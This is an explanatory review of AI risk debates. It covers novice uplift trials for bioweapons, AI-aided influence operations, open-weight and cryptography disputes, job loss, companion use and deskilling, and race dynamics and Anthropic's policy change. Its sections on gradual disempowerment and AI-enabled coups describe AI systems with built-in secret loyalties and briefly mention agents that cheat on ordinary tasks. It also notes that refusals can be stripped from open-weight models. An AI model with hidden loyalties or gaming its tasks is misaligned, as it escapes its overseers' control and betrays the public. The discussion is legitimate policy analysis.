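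Two other trials involved no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices problems to solve on a computer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives the results of a trial that tested whether a pre-launch version of its Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

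| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices in a laboratory | AI and internet against internet only | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without; no significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices on computers | AI against internet only | About four times as accurate with AI |
| Reflection | 20 novices writing plans | Beam against Kimi K3 | No significant difference |

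The percentages from the laboratory trial represent four successes among 77 people with AI and five among 76 without. With so few successes, a trial can easily miss a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and it reached the success standard for growing cells about six days sooner on average. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

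Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect, and novices who used AI in their study outperformed experts. The two findings are compatible. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

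Reflection concluded from its trial that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial had only 20 participants, too few to establish this, and one outlier affected the averages. Comparing two models also can't show how much either helps beyond what novices could find on the internet, because both could help a great deal and still score the same. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, so the trial couldn't show whether they would have worked.

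Earlier trials are just as mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists a trial by Anthropic with 30 experts and another with eight people in a laboratory. Neither found significant uplift. The paper also lists a controlled trial in which uplift was 2.53-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold with Claude Sonnet 4.

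A sceptic can reasonably say that the best laboratory evidence shows little marginal risk, but that evidence concerns models from mid-2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Lack of practical skill was therefore not the only thing holding the participants back, and better models may help novices more.

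Practical skill may also be a weaker barrier than people assume. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. More than half of each group grew cells, but over 90% failed to complete the core sequence, even with eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory.

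*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that uplift to experts matters more and will come first, so novices may be the wrong people to study. This is plausible, since a trained biologist can spot bad advice and needs less help. There are also far fewer trained biologists than novices, so a small effect on either group could matter.

Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters predicted a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. They presumably expected other obstacles to remain, such as the need for materials and for someone who wants to kill people. But doubling even a small chance of a pandemic would justify a good deal of testing.

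### Propaganda with uneven reach

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. According to OpenAI, as reported in The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by locals who didn't know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. The Iranian operators' AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention.

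Governments forged documents and set up front organisations long before ChatGPT, so AI seems to add only modest risk here. It probably made the writing cheaper and the forgeries quicker. But the campaigns got much of their reach from a physical office and from editors who accepted articles. Mass-produced comments, where AI should help most, had little effect. However, OpenAI could describe only the operators it caught, and more skilful ones may have gone unnoticed or used another developer's model.

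### The dispute over open weights

OpenAI could ban those accounts because ChatGPT runs on servers it controls. The developer of an open-weight model can't cut users off, since people run the model on their own machines and can retrain it to remove its refusals. A law that required developers to prevent misuse might mean some engineering work for a closed company but make it impossible for an open-weight developer to release anything. Closed companies compete with open-weight models and also issue many of the warnings about misuse, so it isn't surprising that critics suspect them of wanting to exclude rivals.

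Amodei's proposals show how this can happen even under a rule that sounds neutral. *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that the cyber risks have arrived and that biological ones may soon follow. It calls for mandatory third-party testing of models above a computing threshold, with government power to block or reverse a dangerous release. Amodei accepts that regulation can reduce a technology's benefits and that regulators often lack the information to weigh costs well. The threshold would spare many small developers. But a government can order a company to switch off a closed model, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June, whereas nobody can recall copies of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Open-weight developers would therefore have only one chance to get the decision right, which places a heavier burden on them but is also a reason to test their models more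 carefully before release.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot may have accepted the lower score to reassure customers or governments, but it had no obvious interest in rules against open-weight models, so its decision is hard to explain as an attempt to shut out open-weight competitors.

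The measure has an advantage over refusals, because a user who strips out a model's refusals doesn't restore what it never learned. But it is only a partial safeguard. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new model was much better at hacking even after the cut. A determined group could also train the new model further on the missing material.

Defenders of openness also have good arguments. A hospital or ministry that cannot send confidential data or code to an outside company can run an open-weight model on its own computers. Independent researchers can study such a model in detail, and no company or government can suddenly take it away. Cheap tools would also help groups like the PHP Foundation, which maintain public software on very little money.

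The PHP case doesn't show that defenders need open weights. The researchers who reported the flaws had used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Open-weight models matter more to defenders who can't afford or access closed ones.

Supporters of open weights can also argue that releasing a model adds little marginal risk when closed models are more capable. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. But the closed models have filters and monitoring, and for a criminal who wants to avoid those, the best open-weight model may be the most capable one available.

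A related dispute about cryptography began in December. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings, which they believed posed no immediate threat to the public, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

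*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, opposes slowing the research because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others will find the same weaknesses anyway, a pause mainly takes away time defenders could have spent building replacements. Goldwasser also wants careful disclosure, so the argument doesn't support publishing every attack at once or releasing the weights of every model that can find one.

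Goldwasser's argument is strongest if rivals are close behind. In October, Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). The largest web hosts got their PHP fixes in less time than that. Replacing the world's cryptography is much slower, and standardising quantum-resistant methods has already taken nearly a decade.

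## The argument from effects on work, relationships and power

AI can also cause harm when no system malfunctions and no user intends it, because many people's reasonable choices can add up to a bad result.

Suppose every accounting firm in a city trains its recruits on routine bookkeeping. An AI system then does this work for less, so each firm stops hiring recruits. Ten years later, none of the firms can find an experienced accountant. Nobody wanted the shortage, and the software did what the firms asked. A firm that had kept training recruits would have paid for it alone, and its competitors could have hired them away.

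Safety work on such harms would mean measuring them early and changing products, rules or institutions before the damage becomes hard to undo. This work is harder to justify than testing whether a model helps people build weapons, because the choices that cause the harm also bring benefits. Cheaper bookkeeping, for example, helps every shop that needs its accounts done. Advocates must show that AI causes the harm and that the harm outweighs the benefits.

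### Call centres and the future of work

For more than a decade, call centres gave many people in poorer countries a way into office work. In October 2026, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that this route was narrowing. It found that the number of call centre workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, and had fallen year on year in each of the latest eight quarters but in no other quarter since 2009.

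The decline coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, but that alone is weak evidence that they caused it. Revelio Labs also reports that in middle-income countries, call centre employment used to move in step with other office and administrative jobs. After ChatGPT launched, it stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing. A general downturn would probably have affected both. But something other than AI could have reduced call centre jobs in particular, such as apps that let customers solve their own problems.

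The workers who leave don't usually do well. Among those in middle-income countries who change jobs, only 10.8% move into better-paid fields such as technical support or software, where the median raise is between 7% and 13%. Half stay in customer service or take sales or office work, and most of them earn less than before.

Figures from the Philippines seem to conflict with this. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), an article by the economist JC Punongbayan, cites industry figures showing that contact centres and related business services there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. Both sets of figures could be right, because the Philippine total covers more than call centres, and one country can gain jobs while the world loses them. AI may even help move work abroad. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries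 can trade labour more easily when language is less of an obstacle.

Punongbayan warns that an industry can grow even if AI has displaced some of its workers. If it would have added 100,000 workers without AI, for example, an increase of 60,000 would still mean 40,000 jobs lost to AI. Nobody knows the real figure. The wider evidence is mixed. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and employment in the United States, and the International Labour Organization concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited. But Stanford researchers found that Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI were falling behind their peers in less exposed jobs, largely because employers were hiring fewer of them. The accounting example would lead one to expect this pattern, but the Stanford team calls it an early, descriptive indicator, not an estimate of what AI caused.

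Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, think that the disruption of people's agency and dignity at work may be the greatest immediate risk from AI. They argue that people borrow when they earn little and save when they earn more, which works if they can roughly predict their careers. If AI makes careers unpredictable, families have to save out of fear and can't commit to much. They also argue that AI makes once-scarce skills plentiful and so lowers what people can charge for them, while investors, who live on capital, lose nothing. They say AI companies are often "extractive institutions", a term the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use for institutions that concentrate wealth and power in a few hands.

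Advocates' best evidence of effects on work comes from online freelancing. Demirci and colleagues found that after ChatGPT appeared, posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% compared with posts for manual-intensive work. Image-generating tools reduced posts for image creation by 17%. The comparison strengthens the case that AI was the cause, though fewer job posts don't necessarily mean lower incomes.

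Hazra and colleagues want support for displaced workers and payments to people whose work trains AI models. An economist might reply that much of this is a distribution problem. If AI makes a country richer, the government can tax the winners and compensate the losers without changing any AI system. That is a good reply as long as governments remain willing to tax and compensate.

### Companions and lost skills

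Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier.

Gallup's researchers say that their findings cannot show that AI companions make people lonely. Lonely people may turn to AI for company, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may lead to both. AI companions could even make people less lonely despite the correlation, just as hospitals help patients although patients are sicker than other people. About 93% of the respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so few of them can have replaced all their friends with software.

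Some adult users report strong attachments to AI. Elon University surveyed 1,000 American adults who already used AI for emotional or social purposes (Rainie and Husser, 2026, *The Rise of AI Companions*). Of these, 38% said they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), and 20% said their AI companion was at times more reliable or supportive than friends or family. Because the survey covered only existing users, it can't show how common such attachments are among adults in general.

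Attachment also differs from addiction. In *Brainrot*, a review of research on dependence and lost skills, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) use a definition of addiction that requires repeatedly failing to control a behaviour and continuing it despite serious harm. Someone who would merely miss a chatbot doesn't meet that definition, and psychiatric manuals don't yet recognise addiction to generative AI. They cite a four-week study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users, in which people who spent more time using ChatGPT were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Following people for a month is better than asking them once, but lonelier people may have chosen to use ChatGPT more.

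There is better evidence that AI can interfere with learning. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a trial by Wiles and colleagues in which almost 1,000 business consultants attempted data science tasks that were new to them. Those with AI did better on the tasks but were worse at answering technical questions about the skills involved. They were also more confident in the AI and less able to identify its limitations. In a study of 52 novice programmers, Shen and Tamkin found that those with AI were worse at understanding, reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. They weren't significantly faster either.

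These people failed to learn something, which is different from losing a skill they already had. The review's most striking evidence of skill loss is a study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which doctors who perform colonoscopies did substantially worse after getting used to an AI assistant. But this before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes over the same period, such as harder cases. The review's surveys are even weaker evidence. They find that people who rely more on AI think less critically, but this may be because people who dislike hard thinking rely on AI more.

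Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Adults who use calculators lose some mental arithmetic but are seldom worse off. Doctors who use AI during colonoscopies still need to be able to do them well themselves, because they may have to work without the AI or notice that it has missed something. If people lose the ability to check AI systems while giving them more work, the systems' mistakes become more dangerous.

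Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that an assistant should sometimes ask the user to think before it answers, and should encourage people to spend time away from it. They see no economic incentive for companies to do this, so they also call for regulation.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments may stop needing the people who lose out to AI. Those who hope that governments will compensate these people are assuming that the need will continue.

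Their argument starts with why institutions serve people. People influence institutions by voting, striking and boycotting, but also because institutions can't function without them. Companies need workers and customers. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

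AI could weaken people's power over institutions by doing the work that institutions now need people for. This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies and countries each have a sensible reason to replace people. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country that relies on human soldiers and analysts may fear falling behind one that doesn't.

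As that happens, people lose bargaining power. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. If everyone stopped working and buying for a month, the government would lose nearly 7% of its annual revenue. If AI companies' profits came to supply most of the revenue and people's share fell to 10%, the same protest would cost less than 1%. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue. These states depend less on citizens' taxes and tend to be less responsive to what citizens want. AI could reduce people's bargaining power more than oil does, because it could also replace officials and police.

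Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on healthy institutions to correct failing ones shifts the burden onto the healthy ones. If the economy no longer supports people, for example, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would depend on them for very little. The companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the state.

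People might live comfortably for a while, richer than today but with little say in how their society develops, while the economy increasingly serves AI systems' purposes. In the worst case, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems made more profitable use of those resources. Kulveit and colleagues count the permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe. This loss could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so aligning each system would not be enough to prevent it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

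Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario treats technology as the driving force and people as bystanders. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another but, in Jedlička's view, none in which losses provoke resistance that slows the process. People usually resist a slide towards catastrophe by forming movements, changing their minds and electing different governments.

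There are signs of such a response. American legislators of both parties are backing a Keep Call Centers in America Bill. It is aimed mainly at offshoring but would also make companies disclose their use of AI in customer service and let callers ask for a human agent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist will lose out to competitors who don't, and that AI surveillance could let a state suppress protest before it has any effect. The second point is strong once the state has such tools, but people have years to act before then. Jedlička's objection makes the outcome less certain but not harmless, since Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major conflict, much as fear of a bank's failure can make the bank fail.

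The comparison with oil states is also less decisive than it looks. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one while earning a great deal from it, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of revenue. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its ministries and army, and a state with advanced AI might not.

The argument also depends on AI replacing most human labour. A 5.3% fall in call centre jobs is far short of that, and previous technologies created new work for the people they displaced. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may eventually do nearly all cognitive work, including any new tasks that appear. That is possible, but employment figures can't yet confirm it.

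### Seizing power with AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, also start from rulers' dependence on other people but expect disaster to come faster. Someone who wants to seize a country today needs thousands of people to cooperate, and many of them may refuse. AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would remove that obstacle.

Forethought, the research group that published the report, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the people most likely to attempt this. The report describes three dangers:

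- An AI workforce could be loyal to one leader instead of to the law.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into an AI system, which would then serve that person after a government or army had adopted it.
- A few people could keep the best systems for planning, weapons development and hacking to themselves.

A coup of this kind is a form of misuse, because someone has to plot it. It still belongs with gradual disempowerment because ordinary choices would make it possible. For example, an army might automate its logistics to save money and its drones to save lives, and only later discover that one person could command both.

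The two scenarios call for somewhat different precautions. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties, and they want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier. These steps would make it harder for one group to get far ahead, but they wouldn't stop companies and ministries from replacing their staff with AI. Giving the state enough power to redistribute the wealth from AI might slow gradual disempowerment, but it would also give more power to whoever captured the state.

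One objection is that the report focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy. An AI model also can't occupy a parliament without robots or people. Rival companies and governments would have capable AI too, and could use it to defend themselves. This last point is strong while the leading developers are only months apart, but it would be weaker if one of them secretly pulled ahead by using its AI to improve its AI.

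Someone plotting a coup would also need AI that obeys reliably, so the agents that cheat on ordinary tasks would be unsuitable. This is only partly reassuring, because a plotter who gave weapons to an unreliable system might lose control of both the coup and the system.

### What "safety" should cover

Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Among some 18,000 papers from 2025, they found ten about threats to cognitive or mental health. Two of these were about addiction and none was about deskilling. The companies' technical documents also contained little on these subjects. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and psychologists and education researchers publish elsewhere, so there is certainly more research than they found. Still, technical AI researchers seem to have studied these subjects very little.

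Chalkidis and Søgaard offer several explanations. Companies have to obey existing laws, and customers want products they can trust. A violent image is easier to detect than a habit that develops over months of conversation. Academic researchers also tend to study the subjects that the industry chooses. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that this list rests heavily on their own perception.

Those who want a wide definition of safety fear that a narrow one lets companies choose which harms count. A company could advertise its chatbot as safe because it passed every test for bioweapons and cyberattacks, even if it was making teenagers dependent on it. Hazra and colleagues argue that safety cannot be separated from economic justice. They think AI researchers should care about the people their systems replace, and not leave the matter to economists.

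Supporters of a narrow definition of safety have reasonable fears too. The field is small, and a virologist who tests models for dangerous advice has no special knowledge of pensions. A wide definition could also give safety regulators too much power. If a government could block any model that failed a safety review, and safety included employment, accountants could ask it to block a model for doing accounts well. People who agree that nobody should help terrorists make a virus may disagree sharply about blocking that model, and the dispute could weaken support for the regulator's work on viruses. Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from these other harms is a separate, empirical question.

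*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists gradual loss of control among catastrophic risks but places much of the expected work on it after development, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. This suggests a workable way to divide the work. AI developers can measure whether their products make users dependent and look for hidden loyalties, but they can't decide how a country should tax AI profits. Calling all of it safety work doesn't give any single regulator authority over everything, and it does little harm if each task goes to people who know how to do it.

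### Whose interests the argument serves

Nationalising every AI company would not remove these harms. A ministry could automate its call centres to save money, just as a bank could. Nationalisation might even make a coup easier, because it would bring the most powerful AI systems under a single head of state.

The argument is also an odd one for frontier companies to promote. If it is right, their own leaders could plot coups, their profits threaten workers and democracy, and their products are at fault for holding people's attention. A cynic can still see a commercial use for some of it, because a chief executive who warns that AI will soon replace most office workers is also telling investors that the product works.

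That may explain some warnings about jobs, but it doesn't explain the remedies. Royalties for training data would raise the companies' costs, and people would spend less time with a chatbot that told them to see their friends. Audits for secret loyalties might burden a small developer more than a large one, so a critic could suspect the leading companies of favouring them. Those companies would have less reason to favour requiring governments to buy from several suppliers, since that would guarantee business to their rivals.

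## The argument that competing companies will do too little

A company whose AI broke out of its control or helped a terrorist would suffer too, so it has some reason to prevent such harm. According to a standard argument in economics, that reason isn't strong enough, even if nobody at the company is careless or greedy.

### Who pays for an accident

An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than those who made it. A factory that dumps waste in a river saves on disposal, while the people who fish downstream lose their catch. Their losses don't appear in the factory's accounts, so it dumps more than it would if its owner also owned the fishery.

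In an invented example, an AI company worth $500 billion faces a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. It could halve that chance by spending $10 billion on safety.

| | Company | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Most it can lose | $500 billion | $5 trillion |
| Expected loss at a 1% chance | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected loss at a 0.5% chance | $2.5 billion | $25 billion |
| Saving | $2.5 billion | $25 billion |
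| Saving minus the $10 billion cost | −$7.5 billion | +$15 billion |

The company declines to spend the money, even though it knows the risk exactly, because it can lose no more than its own value. The other $4.5 trillion of damage would fall on other people. The company would break even on the spending only if it were worth $2 trillion.

Safety research has a related problem because much of it is a *public good*, which people can use without paying and without leaving less for others. Suppose a better way to catch cheating models would cost $50 million to develop and be worth $20 million to each of five companies, or $100 million in total. A company that paid for it alone and published it would still lose $30 million, so each one waits for another to do it.

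Nationalising every AI company would weaken this argument, since a government has to care about more of the damage than a company's shareholders do. That makes nationalisation a possible remedy, but it doesn't mean the argument serves any company. Countries would still compete with each other.

### A race with a prize for finishing first

Competition makes caution riskier for a company, because one that takes time over safety may lose to one that doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled this mathematically two years before OpenAI was founded.

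In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

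Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of races that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when:

*s = μ / (e × n)*

If this is more than 1, the teams take complete precautions. Adding teams reduces safety, because a team that will probably lose has little to give up by taking risks.

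The table applies the formulas in the paper to a race with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about capability makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to cut precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, so a leader ahead by 0.3 would run a 70% risk of disaster in this race.

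Armstrong and colleagues find that lower enmity always reduces the risk. With five teams and no information, halving enmity (*e*) cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. More teams usually increase the risk, but they can reduce it if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Extra teams then make it more likely that the winner is a strong team with no need to take risks.

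The percentages apply only to the model, which has a single finish line and no customers, courts or governments. Real companies release one model after another, so a cautious company can fall behind and catch up later. Some precautions also improve a product without delaying it. The model still shows how sensible teams can end up taking risks they would all prefer to avoid.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. This advice deserves some suspicion because it would suit a company that wanted fewer rivals. Having fewer teams might make the race safer, but it would also concentrate power over AI, which would make a coup easier.

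### Anthropic's dropped commitment

Anthropic cited this kind of pressure when it weakened its safety policy. The first version, from September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the commitment.

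The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic aims to follow those recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

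In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) described three difficulties with the old policy: tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged that the level of security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

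Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that the old promise was also less firm than it looked. Since the second version of the policy, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because admitting it could force the company to stop work.

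Williams and Freund conclude that honesty about these limits is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation. Amodei has since called for binding rules.

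Others were more pessimistic. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Chris Painter of METR said that Anthropic had gone into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models' abilities. In November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety said that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Its organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web.

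The decision is good evidence that competition weakens promises, since Anthropic had built much of its reputation on caution. It is weaker evidence that competition had already made Anthropic's models less safe, because the company kept its existing safeguards and wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. A company that only wanted to keep releasing models could have given the same explanation.

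Anthropic's reasoning depends on its being more careful than its rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where all the teams are alike, a team that quits usually makes the race safer. If one of five teams drops out when nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk in the table falls from 60% to 50%. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, interviewed by Gilson (2026), says each laboratory justifies staying in the race by thinking "maybe I'm safer than the other people," but most of them must be wrong.

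Later events suggest that Anthropic had some room to be cautious alone. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that its shares rose by about 7%. One morning's share price doesn't show why investors were buying, and six weeks is much less than the years that some safeguards might take.

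### How much a society should spend

To estimate how much spending on AI safety would be enough, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that American agencies put on a life when they write safety rules, which is about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones also points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

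In the main calculation, Jones assumes a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction at the end of a ten-year period. He also assumes that spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and that spending one year's entire GDP would eliminate half of this removable part. He gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows how this result changes when one input changes.

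| Change to the inputs | Best spending per year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 29.5% |

The answer can also be zero. Spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar does enough good, which is roughly when this product exceeds 1:

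*share of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates × number of years × willingness to pay*

Willingness to pay here means how many years of GDP people would give up to eliminate the removable risk. With the main inputs, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk of extinction were only 0.1%, the product would be 0.3, and the best level of spending would be zero.

Jones then ran the calculation 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about 65% of the runs it was at least 1%, which Gilson puts at more than $310 billion a year for the United States, but in 33% it was zero.

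The effectiveness of spending has the least evidence behind it of any input, since nobody has tried anything on this scale. The random draws don't solve this, because Jones had to choose their ranges. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about estimates of extinction risk apply here too.

The right figure could be far below 8.1% and still justify spending more than we do now. Even if each of the field's roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents cost $1 million a year, the total would be $1.1 billion. If Jones's 1% were a hundred times too high, the corrected amount would still be nearly three times that total. A stronger objection would be that the right figure is zero, because the risk is tiny or because money can't reduce it.

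Jones ends the paper by noting the "huge externalities" of what AI laboratories do, and asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to fund safety research. Jones doesn't claim that the companies should pay for all this voluntarily.

### What already rewards safety, and what delay costs

The worked example leaves out reputation, which may be worth a great deal. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on recruits, customers and the media rewarding good practice, and there are signs this works. According to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first one. Anthropic also says its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons.

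In the example, the company would need another $7.5 billion of benefit to go ahead. A better reputation could provide that if customers cared enough and could see the difference. But customers mostly pay for protection from harm to themselves. A bank will pay extra for a model that doesn't leak its data, but it has much less reason to do so for one that refuses to help a stranger make a virus, especially since other banks would benefit just as much.

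Liability law makes companies pay for some of the harm they do to strangers by letting victims recover damages. It works best when the company has enough to cover the damage. If the worst accident in the example cost $400 billion, the company could lose the full amount, and halving the risk would save both the company and society $2 billion. Spending $10 billion to halve it would then not be worthwhile for either. Liability fails when the damage exceeds what the company owns, or when victims can't prove who caused it. Amodei opposes weakening existing liability but argues that it can't ensure safety without regulation. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

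Another objection is that if AI would help cure diseases, people would die during a delay who could have been saved. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year. A six-month delay would then lead to 500,000 more deaths. If the delay also cut the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it would save an average of 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive. But if it cut the risk by half as much, it would save only 400,000 and do more harm than good. These figures are invented too, but they show how small changes in the estimates can reverse the answer.

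In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asks how large a chance of AI killing everyone people should accept in return for much faster growth. Under one common assumption about how much people value extra income, the answer is 33%. If extra income matters less than this to people who are already rich, the answer drops to 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, the answer would be about 25% even under this second assumption.

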